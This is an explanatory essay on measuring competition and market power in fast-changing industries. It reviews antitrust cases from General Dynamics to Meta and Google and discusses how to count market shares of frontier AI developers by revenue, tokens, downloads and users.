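| Product | Quality | Price | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 4 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 5 | 1 | Yes |

A count of effective rivals has to count firms, not products. If different firms make A, B and D, three firms are on the frontier, but if one firm makes both A and D and another makes B, there are only two. The OECD reports the number of AI developers on the frontier, along with how briefly their models stay there.

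A place on the frontier does not guarantee sales. If every buyer valued one unit of quality at 1, buyers would gain 6 from product B and 4 from each of the other frontier products, so everyone would buy B. The count can also be too low, because the maker of C could return to the frontier by cutting its price to just under 3, and this possibility may already limit what B's maker can charge.

The result also depends on how we measure quality and price. The OECD calculates quality as a weighted sum of several scores, and different weights could put different products on the frontier. The price of AI models is measured per token, a small unit of text, but according to the OECD brief, AI systems that work through a task on their own use many more tokens. A model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens for the same task costs 50% more for that task.

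### False turnover and misleading calm

A firm can create rapid turnover by replacing its own products. If it releases a new best product every three months for two years, product tenure is three months, but firm tenure is 24 months. If the old version's share falls from 90% to 0 and the new one's rises from 0 to 90%, the instability index is 180 points for products and 0 for firms. Only firm tenure shows whether the leader has been losing to rivals, though product tenure is still useful to a buyer who wants to know how soon a purchase will be out of date.

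Measurement error can also create apparent turnover between firms. Suppose one product is always one point better than another, but each monthly test score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The worse product will come first in about 24% of tests. Over twelve months, the apparent leader will change about four times, although the true order stays the same. A sensible rule is to count a change only if the new leader's advantage is larger than the likely error or persists in later tests. If two products are almost equal, recording a tie is more accurate than recording a series of short leads.

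Conversely, an average over past years may hide the end of a contest. Suppose the lead changes six times in 24 months and then not at all in the next 24. Over the whole period, the monthly chance of displacement is 6/48, or 12.5%, and the expected tenure is eight months. But if the chance had been 12.5% throughout, a lead would have had only a 4% chance of lasting the final 24 months, so the chance of displacement has probably fallen.

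If the lead stopped changing hands, that alone would not show why. The followers may have given up, as some did in Goettler and Gordon's simulations, or they may be improving as fast as the leader without passing it. Research spending and the performance gap can help distinguish these cases. If the followers have cut their research and the gap is widening, earlier turnover is of little use in predicting future turnover.

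No single measure answers every question, but some combinations are better suited to particular ones.

| Question | Measures to use together |
|---|---|
| How much business has moved between firms? | Instability index over short and long intervals, and the correlation of shares |
| How often do rivals overtake the leader? | Firm tenure, including unfinished leads, and rank changes larger than the measurement error |
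| How much market power does the leader have now? | The performance gap in money, the leader's margin, and the firms on the price-performance frontier |
| How large is the reward for winning? | Margin and expected tenure |
| Could a rival take the lead soon? | Recent tenure, the performance gap in months, independent research efforts, and shares of research and scarce inputs |

The question about the near future is the hardest to answer, because no formula converts a three-month gap and five research efforts into a probability. How long recent leaders kept the lead can provide a starting estimate, such as the 46% chance of losing it within a year. If two of the five efforts have since closed for lack of chips, the true chance is probably lower, but how much lower is a matter of judgement.

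## How courts and competition authorities read shares in fast-changing industries

Courts and competition authorities must judge whether a leading firm will keep its position, although no formula gives them the probability. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolization, a court must decide whether a firm has monopoly power, meaning that it could profitably charge well above the competitive price. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union uses the similar idea of a dominant position. Both laws require a yes-or-no answer, although market power comes in degrees. Under both, a firm may legally hold such a position but may not abuse it or protect it unfairly. Merger cases always need a forecast, because the court or authority must judge what would happen if two firms became one.

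Evidence that an industry is changing may affect how a court measures shares, what it infers from a high share, which products it counts in the relevant market, or what remedy it orders.

### Coal output and coal reserves

In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled on the merger of two coal producers, Freeman and United Electric. The government relied on evidence of past output. The two firms together mined about 22% of Illinois coal in 1967, and the four largest producers' share of the state's output had risen from 54.5% to 75.2% in ten years. Under the court's decisions of the 1960s, figures like these would probably have been enough for the court to find the merger unlawful.

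The way people bought coal had changed, though the product hardly had. The main customers were now electricity companies, which signed long-term contracts, so a ton delivered in 1967 might reflect a deal made years before. A producer could compete for the next contract only if it had coal it had not yet promised. United Electric ranked fifth in Illinois by output, but it held less than 1% of producers' reserves in Illinois, Indiana and western Kentucky. Only 4 million of its 52 million tons of mineable reserves were uncommitted.

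The court let the merger stand by five votes to four. It judged United Electric by its share of uncommitted coal reserves, which measured what the company could still offer better than its share of sales did. The court did not treat uncertainty about the future as an excuse for a high share. A share of a scarce input is a good measure only if the firm can't easily get more of that input, and the trial court had found that United Electric could neither acquire new reserves nor develop deep mines. The same reasoning could count against a merger if a firm with few sales held most of the uncommitted coal.

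### A 95% share behind a barrier

In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered a finding that Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. Its share would still have been more than 80% if Apple's operating system had been counted. Microsoft argued that because software changed so quickly, the court should require direct proof of monopoly power instead of inferring it from market share.

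The judges in the Microsoft case acknowledged the debate about how far the usual competition rules suit fast-changing industries. They cited Schumpeter and found no consensus among commentators. They also recognised that the theory could support either side, because a high margin might be a fair return on risky research or the result of overcharging customers who could not switch. They agreed with Microsoft that current share alone can be "misleading", since new rivals may enter.

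But besides share, the trial judge had relied on what the court called the applications barrier to entry. Most buyers want an operating system that already runs many programs, and most programmers write for the system that already has many users. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM's rival system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak, and its difficulty in attracting more held it back. The barrier protected Windows whatever its quality, so Microsoft could "stave off even superior new rivals." A system that performed better than Windows might therefore still fail to outsell it.

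The court also had to decide how soon a rival must arrive to be counted in the market. Netscape's browser and the Java programming system were examples of middleware, software that other programs can run on without relying directly on the operating system. If enough programmers had used middleware, their programs would have worked on any computer and the applications barrier would have eroded. The trial judge expected this to take several years, so the court left middleware out of the relevant market. It reasoned that only products that can enter fairly quickly limit what the leader can charge now.

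Microsoft argued that it was contradictory to exclude from the market the products it was accused of suppressing. The court disagreed, because a product may be too distant a threat to limit today's price and still be worth protecting. This fits the quality-ladder model, in which a future rival shortens the leader's time in the lead without reducing its current margin.

The ruling is a weaker test of the economics than it may appear, because appeal judges overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, and Microsoft often didn't challenge the findings that mattered. If Microsoft had challenged them more fully, the court would have had to examine more closely how long the barrier was likely to last.

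### An 80% share that might not last

Ten years later, a European case involving a similar share had a different result. The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, cleared Microsoft's purchase of Skype in October 2011. Cisco and a smaller communications company, Messagenet, challenged the clearance. In *Cisco Systems Inc. v European Commission* (2013), the General Court of the European Union recorded that Microsoft and Skype together would have 80 to 90% of video calls on Windows computers, the narrowest segment the Commission examined. That share implies an HHI of at least 6,400.

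The court upheld the clearance. The central passage of its judgment, quoted on the blog Chilling Competition (2014), describes consumer communications as a fast-growing sector with short innovation cycles, where large shares "may turn out to be ephemeral." Telecompaper's *EU court rejects Cisco appeal against Microsoft-Skype deal* (2013) reports that the court also found Microsoft weaker on tablets and smartphones, which were becoming more important for consumer calls. According to a Commission statement quoted in Softpedia's *EU court cleared Microsoft's acquisition of the Skype platform*, charging for calls would only have encouraged users to switch to services that were still free.

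It is hard to tell how much the short innovation cycles mattered on their own, because free alternatives limit a firm's price immediately, even if its share never falls. If Skype's users had been as locked in as Windows users, the claim that market shares were ephemeral would have been a weak reason to allow the merger.

The General Court of the European Union was also reviewing the Commission's forecast. It explained that the Commission has to base its decision on the most likely economic outcome of a merger, and it rejected Cisco's argument that the Commission could clear a deal at this stage only if it was sure beyond reasonable doubt that there was no problem. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Skype's lead was bound to be short.

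Chilling Competition also objects to the Commission leaving the market's boundaries open and analysing the narrowest possible segment. A challenger would then have to prove that this segment was a real market, which it almost never could, and the Commission's reasoning would escape review. The blog is not neutral, since its co-author Alfonso Lamadrid was one of Cisco's lawyers. Its objection is still fair, because an 80% share means little if nobody has established that the segment is a market.

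Events have been kind to the forecast. Other services overtook Skype, and Microsoft closed it in 2025.

### A market that changed during the case

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, claiming that the company had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on 18 November 2025. His decision for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), depends mainly on which apps belong in the market.

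In its case against Meta, the FTC defined the market as Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, arguing that people use them to keep up with friends. By the time of the trial, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, largely from strangers, much as they did on TikTok and YouTube.

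Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by Meta's expert, the economist John List, who tracked the phones of 6,000 people. List paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two thirds. Those paid to use Instagram less moved the most time to YouTube, followed by Facebook and TikTok. TikTok gained the most relative to how much they had used each app before.

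The experiment is good evidence that people regard these apps as alternatives, but $4 an hour is a much larger change than the 5% in the usual test for defining a market. Boasberg accepted that no evidence in the case directly measured whether users would leave if Meta made its apps slightly worse. A test that starts from the current price can also make the market look too wide, because a monopolist may already have raised its price to the point where buyers are ready to leave. This error is called the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about plastic wrapping. The FTC raised this objection without success.

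After defining the market, Boasberg had to measure the shares of apps that are free to use. People often use several suppliers' products, which economists call multihoming. Someone who spends two minutes on Instagram and two hours on TikTok counts as one user of each, so Boasberg preferred to measure time spent and used the number of users as a check.

| Apps in the market | Measure in 2025 | Meta's share |
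|---|---|---|
| With TikTok and YouTube | Time spent | About 30% |
| With TikTok but not YouTube | Time spent | 54% |
| With TikTok but not YouTube | Monthly users | 59% |
| With TikTok but not YouTube | Daily users | 62% |

The last three figures come from the FTC's expert. Outside data that Meta normally uses put its share of time, excluding YouTube, at 42%, but Boasberg gave them less weight because they contained inaccuracies. He held that 30% could not establish monopoly power as a matter of law, and he considered even 54% too low given earlier cases and Meta's declining position. He quoted an earlier ruling that "it is not market share that counts, but the ability to maintain market share." According to a count he cited, the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power with a share below 75%.

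His evidence that the share was falling is rather weak. He compared an estimate of 58% for 2022 with one of 54% for 2025, but the estimates came from different experts, so some of the four-point difference may come from their methods. TikTok's growth from nothing in 2018 to more than 170 million American users a month is stronger evidence that the market was open to at least one entrant.

The FTC also pointed to Meta's high profits. Boasberg replied that they might be the reward for successful research or good management, and that the agency's experts had not ruled this out. This is a modest form of the argument that high margins pay for innovation. He found only that the FTC had failed to show the profits came from a monopoly, not that they were necessary to induce Meta's research.

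The FTC had to prove that Meta held monopoly power in 2025, because the law under which it sued allows an injunction only against a current or imminent violation. The ruling therefore did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly when it bought Instagram.

### AI rivals and the Google remedy

In the Google search case, the change came too late to affect the finding of monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in general search, where it handled nearly 90% of US queries. It had paid Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement.

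Mehta refused both requests on 2 September 2025. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Generative AI had hardly featured in the first trial but was central to the hearings on the remedy. He thought that the companies behind the new chatbots were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. He therefore preferred a cautious remedy, though he admitted that choosing one required him to predict the future, which is not a judge's strength.

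He didn't conclude that the AI companies had ended Google's monopoly. But his ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's Gemini app, so that Google can't use such contracts to hold back the new rivals. A threat too undeveloped to limit Google's power could still affect the remedy, much as middleware could deserve protection even though it was outside Microsoft's market.

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit warned in 2001 that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry." It cancelled an order to split Microsoft in two, partly because the trial judge had not held a hearing to update the evidence on remedies. Judge Mehta held such hearings in the Google case. But his remedy, which lets Google keep Chrome and continue paying for placement, still depends on AI rivals growing as he expected.

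### The guidance in force

Authorities publish guidelines so that firms can predict how they will read such evidence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) cover dominant firms that exclude their rivals. They take effect on 10 October 2026 and replace the 2008 guidance, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026).

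Except in unusual circumstances, the Commission treats a very large share held over a sustained period, particularly 50% or more, as by itself evidence of dominance. Below 50%, other factors, such as the number and strength of rivals, matter more. Below 40%, dominance is generally unlikely but still possible if customers depend on the firm or its rivals lack capacity. The law firm White & Case calls the 40% threshold a "soft safe harbor" and says the 2024 draft did not include it.

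The European Commission, citing the Skype case, says high market shares may be less useful where innovation cycles are short, though shares that stay high may still be reliable. It usually measures shares over a year but may choose another period, and it may use research spending or patents where firms invest heavily in research. Its list of entry barriers includes data, talent, access to inputs and the money to buy up innovators. A firm may be dominant even while it makes losses.

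These guidelines don't give "sustained" a fixed meaning; the Commission says it depends on the product and market. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* notes that the guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts and authorities may follow them.

The Commission's revised merger guidelines are still a draft. Weil's *Scale on up* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates it to 30 April 2026 and expected a final version by the end of the year. In September, Financier Worldwide's *New era for merger control* (2026) still described that version as forthcoming. A copy of the draft attached to a response from the industry group ERT (2026) carries a notice that the Commission has neither adopted nor endorsed it. Until the Commission adopts new guidelines, its 2004 guidelines apply to mergers between competitors.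 They start from current shares but allow adjustments for reasonably certain changes, such as a firm's entry or exit.

The EU's draft revised merger guidelines would give past market shares less weight in certain markets, as Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* explains. This could help merging firms whose high shares are unlikely to last. The draft could also hurt merging firms with low shares, because it formally recognises lost competition in innovation as a reason to oppose a merger, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*.

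The 2023 US Merger Guidelines combine HHI thresholds with similar allowances for change. The agencies prefer measures of share that reflect a firm's future importance. Merging firms can argue that new entry will restore competition, but the entry must be timely, likely and sufficient. The agencies also regard an entrenched leader as temporarily vulnerable when technology changes, so they are more suspicious if the leader buys a young rival then. The guidelines cover only mergers, so in monopolization cases US courts rely mainly on earlier judgments.

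### How consistently the rule is applied

The cases suggest a working rule: a share opens the inquiry, and evidence about entry, durability and barriers decides it.

| Case | Share at issue | Main evidence about the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | About 22% of Illinois output | Few uncommitted reserves | Merger allowed |
| Microsoft | Over 95% | A strong barrier, with possible rivals years away | Monopoly power |
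| Cisco | 80–90% of a narrow segment | Free alternatives and a move to phones | Merger allowed |
| Meta | About 30%, or 42% to 54% without YouTube | TikTok's growth | No monopoly power |
| Google | Nearly 90% | AI rivals growing but not yet a match | Monopoly power, cautious remedy |

The rule describes high shares better than low ones. Windows and Skype had similar shares, and the outcomes differed mostly because barriers and alternatives did. Meta's share of time, about 30%, was enough by itself to end the inquiry. Treating a low share as decisive makes some sense, because low shares are usually more reliable evidence than high ones. But the outcome then depends heavily on where the market's boundaries are drawn. Boasberg found YouTube's inclusion "more debatable" than TikTok's, and without YouTube Meta's share would have been 42% or 54%, depending on the data.

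The courts are less consistent about how soon a rival must arrive. In the Microsoft case, several years was too long. In the Skype case, a shift to phones and tablets that was still under way counted in the firm's favour. None of the courts specified how soon or how likely a rival's arrival must be. One reason for the difference is that courts assess future competition in merger cases and existing power in monopolization cases.

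The outcome can also depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a leader will keep its power, an agency that has to prove monopoly power will lose. A rival that challenges an approved merger will probably lose too, because balanced evidence doesn't show that the approval was a clear error. The leader wins in both cases, even though nobody has shown that its lead will be short.

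Delay adds to this advantage where an agency has to prove current market power. A leader with a 10% chance of losing its place each year has a 41% chance of losing it during a five-year case. The FTC could then not get an injunction under the law it used against Meta, even if the firm had broken the law and overcharged its buyers for years. Those buyers might still sue for damages. The judges in the Microsoft case thought such suits could still deter firms when an order would come too late to change the market.

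## Counting the market shares of frontier AI developers

The Meta case depended largely on which apps belonged in the market. The same question is harder for frontier AI developers, the firms that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance available. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, but in the spring of 2025 Claude had only a fiftieth of ChatGPT's web traffic, and Meta led in downloads in late 2025.

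*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four possible measures of market share: revenue, downloads, web traffic and the number of tokens that models process. Thomas argues that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to find because developers supply models in so many ways.

### Which products compete

The relevant market could be defined in at least four ways. Consumers use assistants such as ChatGPT, mostly for free. Companies pay for access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send the model requests and receive answers. Programmers buy coding tools that have a model built in. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whereas closed models are available only from their developer or its partners.

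The usual 5% price-rise test works badly for free assistants, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. An authority would have to ask how many people would leave if the free version became slower or carried more advertising. Judge Boasberg had no direct evidence of that kind about Meta's apps.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of just above 1 for the price elasticity of demand for API access. It uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models. If the elasticity is 1.1, a firm that owned all API access and raised the price by 5% would sell 5.5% fewer tokens, and its revenue would fall by 0.8%. It would also save the cost of serving the tokens it no longer sold, so the increase would be profitable if serving a token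 cost more than about 14% of its price. On that estimate, API access could well be a separate market.

However, the estimate comes from day-to-day price differences between companies that serve the same model. The elasticity is higher than it would be for the whole market, because buyers can switch to another seller of the identical model. But it is lower than it would be over a year, because a company can't rewrite its software or buy its own servers in a day. It isn't clear which error is larger.

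Buyers' needs also differ enough that the right markets to measure may be narrower. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted role-play or translation used much weaker ones. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it took most of its business from older Sonnet models and little from other firms. This looks like loyal customers upgrading, and a firm with loyal customers may be able to raise its price. But these buyers were reacting to a better product, so their behavior is weaker evidence of pricing power than their response to a price increase would be.

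A market defined by one level of performance would soon be out of date. In a 2026 journal version of the study, which uses only the OpenRouter data, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about a thousandfold. Buyers used part of the saving to switch to higher-performing models. According to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the token-weighted median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a benchmark index during 2025.

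Coding tools overlap with API access, because many toolmakers buy access to a model and resell it inside their product. If a toolmaker pays Anthropic $60 and charges its own customers $100, adding the two sales counts the $60 twice. Anthropic also sells coding tools and other applications. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), more than half of its customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. This could mean that the two products are becoming substitutes or that companies need both. Only evidence on what customers do when the price of one rises would show which is true.

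### When a downloaded model competes with a hosted one

Running a downloaded open-weight model requires expensive chips, so for most companies the practical alternative to Claude is to pay another company that runs one. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies running models for customers on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. Fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten sellers.

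Revenue is a poor measure of the influence of the firms that make these models. When a hosting company sells access to Meta's Llama, Meta may earn nothing and so have a revenue share of zero. But Llama may limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, just as the follower's product limited the leader's price in the quality-ladder model even though the follower sold nothing.

In 2025 that limit seemed rather loose. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, but Demirer and colleagues found that they consistently handled less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Closed models also rarely changed price. Weighted by use, 0.9% did so in a typical week, compared with 10.5% of open-weight models. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their study, Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter users could have cut their costs by more than 70% by switching from closed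 models to open ones with better benchmark results. Either these users were overpaying by mistake or they cared about something the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability.

The limit had probably tightened by the summer of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut some of its prices to compete with Anthropic and with cheap foreign models. If cheap open-weight models now affect OpenAI's prices, there is a good case for putting their hosted versions in the same market as its API.

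A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is harder to count, because it pays the developer nothing and appears in no published revenue or token count. At most, it is recorded as a single download. Leaving such users out understates the share of open-weight developers, but nobody knows by how much.

### Revenue

Most reports of AI revenue give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews description quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscription revenue by 12, and adds the results. A run rate therefore reflects only about one month of sales, so a fast-growing company's figure depends on which month is used.

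At the beginning of September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion. If they were the only sellers, Anthropic would have 62% of the market and OpenAI 38%. Four weeks later, press reports put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. If Anthropic's had stayed at $65 billion, OpenAI would have led with 52%.

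OpenAI later told investors that its September run rate was almost $50 billion, not almost $70 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Reuters' source said the higher number came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* cites the *Financial Times* for another explanation, that investors had an estimate of $40 billion for August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and added 70% to the estimate. But the 70% covered growth since the start of July, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, so this calculation would have counted some of the growth twice.

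Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later, according to company disclosures reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Financial Express gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

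| Figures compared, in billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rates reported in early September | 65 | 40 | 62% |
| Same figure for Anthropic, first report of OpenAI's September run rate | 65 | 70 | 48% |
| September run rates, with OpenAI's first report | 71 | 70 | 50% |
| September run rates, with OpenAI's later figure | 71 | 50 | 59% |
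| October run rate for Anthropic, September for OpenAI | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Revenue in the third quarter | 17 | 10 | 63% |

The run rates are unaudited, while revenue for a whole quarter is more reliable but less current. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would earn $40 billion a year, well below its September run rate of almost $50 billion, so its sales must have risen steeply towards the end of the quarter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, much closer to its run rate of $71 billion. The quarterly split of 63 to 37 in Anthropic's favour therefore understates OpenAI's share at the end of September.

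The two firms also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own portion of some partners' sales. Axios reports an estimate that Anthropic's revenue would be 6 to 10% lower if it subtracted the cloud companies' cut. The company's prospectus supports this. In 2025 Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales and kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Their cut was therefore about 7.5% of Anthropic's total sales. Subtracting 7.5% from the $71 billion lowers Anthropic's share of the September total only from 59% to 57%.

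An adjustment in the other direction, adding to OpenAI's revenue everything that customers pay Microsoft and other partners for its models, might matter much more. There seems to be no public figure for those sales. But if the $70 billion was a fair estimate of this total, as Reuters' source implied, the two firms were about level in September. Gross revenue is the better basis for market shares because it measures what buyers spend on each firm's models. Net revenue is more useful for judging how much a developer has left to spend on research.

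Company totals also mix several markets. OpenAI's revenue includes subscriptions, advertising and business tools. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage, and the rest came from subscriptions. If that proportion still held in September 2026 and usage-based sales made up half of OpenAI's revenue, which is a guess, Anthropic would have 70% of the two firms' usage-based sales and 33% of their other sales. Its 59% share of their combined revenue would therefore not be an accurate measure of its share in either market.

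All these splits leave out other firms. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta. Google's share is especially hard to estimate because Gemini contributes to several of its parent Alphabet's revenue lines but has none of its own. Alphabet reported third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion for cloud, $63.3 billion for search and related advertising, and $14.3 billion for subscriptions, platforms and devices, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Using all cloud revenue instead would overstate Google's share, because it includes ordinary computing, chip sales and whatever Google earns from reselling Claude, which Anthropic has already counted.

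### Tokens

Token counts avoid some of these problems because they can include free use and don't depend on which company bills the customer. OpenRouter publishes the most detailed counts, broken down by model, while most developers release only occasional totals.

But OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's tokens. It processed a little over 100 trillion in 2025, about as many as Azure's model service processed in the second quarter of that year. Google's APIs handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the rate a year earlier, according to KultureGeek's *Alphabet : des résultats record au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026). The earlier rate was therefore below 8 billion a minute. At 8 billion, Google would have processed OpenRouter's 2025 total in about nine days.

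OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, often at young companies, and nearly half of recent use was for programming. OpenRouter charges about 5% on top of a model's price, so a large company that has settled on one supplier has good reason to buy directly. The marketplace therefore probably attracts customers who like to switch, and its data may overstate how readily customers switch in the market as a whole. The data also exclude use that companies buy by the seat. Google had sold eight million paid seats for Gemini Enterprise by February 2026, according to ITPro's *‘The fastest adoption of any model in our history’*.

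OpenRouter's shares can also change quickly. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reports that open-weight models had 69.1% of its tokens in the latest week, counting only models he could identify as open or closed. A few months earlier their share was less than 30%, which seemed to show that buyers would not switch even to save 90%. Tunguz notes that use surges when developers try new releases, so some of the increase may be temporary. He also cautions that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy."

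Tokens give a cheap model as much weight as an expensive one. If open-weight models cost a tenth as much per token, their share of spending is:

share of spending = (0.691 × 0.1) / (0.691 × 0.1 + 0.309 × 1) = 18%

By the same calculation, 30% of tokens amounts to 4% of spending. Token counts therefore greatly overstate open-weight developers' share of spending, and they also inflate the share of any model that uses many tokens to reach an answer. Actual spending shares could differ, because the 90% saving is for models with equal scores and dates from 2025.

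### Downloads, visits and users

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, publishes download counts. *The Open-Weight AI War* (digidai, 2026) reports that among models with at least a billion parameters, Meta had 23.2% of downloads in late 2025, Alibaba 20%, Mistral 6.8% and DeepSeek 3.8%. Closed models have no downloads, so these shares leave out OpenAI's and Anthropic's main products.

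Another 15.6% of downloads were of compressed versions that private individuals had made from the developers' models. The headline shares don't credit these downloads to the original developers, and doing so could change which firm ranks first. Adding all of them to Meta would raise its share to 38.8%, while adding all of them to Alibaba would put Alibaba first with 35.6%. If they were split between the two firms, Alibaba would need more than about 60% of them to lead.

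A download is also a weak sign of use. A single download may come from a person trying a model for an afternoon or from a hosting company that serves it to thousands of customers. Automated systems inflate the count when they fetch a fresh copy each time they start. Access to this evidence may also change, because both main publishers are reportedly being sold. DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* (2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company, agreed to acquire OpenRouter in August and that Nvidia reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face days later.

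Web traffic has the opposite bias to revenue, because it counts free users and misses nearly all business use through APIs. In May 2025 Claude had 2% as much traffic as ChatGPT, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb cited in Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025). At that time Anthropic had a revenue run rate of $3 billion, and OpenAI expected revenue of more than $12 billion for the year. By these figures, Anthropic had about 2% of the two firms' combined traffic and about 20% of their combined revenue. The traffic figure is now old, and it omits phone app use.

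Counts of users include the apps but raise other difficulties. *Race to a Trillion*, an April newsletter (aicentral, 2026), reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing. Gemini's app had reached one billion users by October, according to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. These figures don't show which app has more users, because they are six months apart and Google's may be monthly, as its count was in February. Someone who opens an assistant once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts.

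Google is also merging its AI answers with ordinary search results. If everyone who sees such an answer counts as a user of an AI assistant, Google's share will be enormous and will include many people who never chose to use one. Excluding them all would miss people who would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Office software that includes an assistant raises the same problem, and measuring revenue instead of users doesn't solve it because the price covers the whole package.

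### Customers who use several models

User counts can also mislead when customers buy from more than one developer. Suppose 100 companies each spend 95% of their AI budget on developer A's models and 5% on developer B's. Both developers have 100 customers, so counting customers gives each half the market and an HHI of 5,000. The HHI based on spending is 9,050.

Demirer and colleagues found that the proportion of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But for most of these firms, a single model accounted for over 90% of use. The researchers suggest that the firms were experimenting rather than relying on different models for different tasks.

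*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had earlier found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. The two findings are compatible, because OpenRouter exists to make using several models easy. An app may also let its users choose a model, in which case it will use several even if each user has a settled preference.

The 90% figure also needs care because the firm-level data come from Azure, where the closed models were mainly from OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic's were not available during the period studied. A company that used GPT models on Azure and spent just as much on Claude through Amazon would appear to rely on OpenAI alone. The data therefore probably overstate how loyal firms were to one developer. However, they also treat two OpenAI models as separate choices, which makes firms look less loyal.

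### What incomplete figures can settle

Thomas concludes that where shares can't be counted comprehensively, an authority has to use a single analysis to assess directly how much competition a developer faces, instead of defining the market, measuring shares and then assessing market power in three separate steps. This is probably right for narrow markets such as API access for programming, where even the largest sellers' revenue is unknown. However, firms then lose the predictability of published thresholds.

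Incomplete figures can still answer some questions about the widest market, which includes everything these developers sell. The European Commission treats a lasting share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance. At the September run rates of $71 billion and $50 billion, Anthropic would have more than 50% only if the remaining developers together sold less than $21 billion a year. Google's cloud business alone has revenue of about $123 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If a fifth of that came from its own models, Anthropic's share would be slightly below half.

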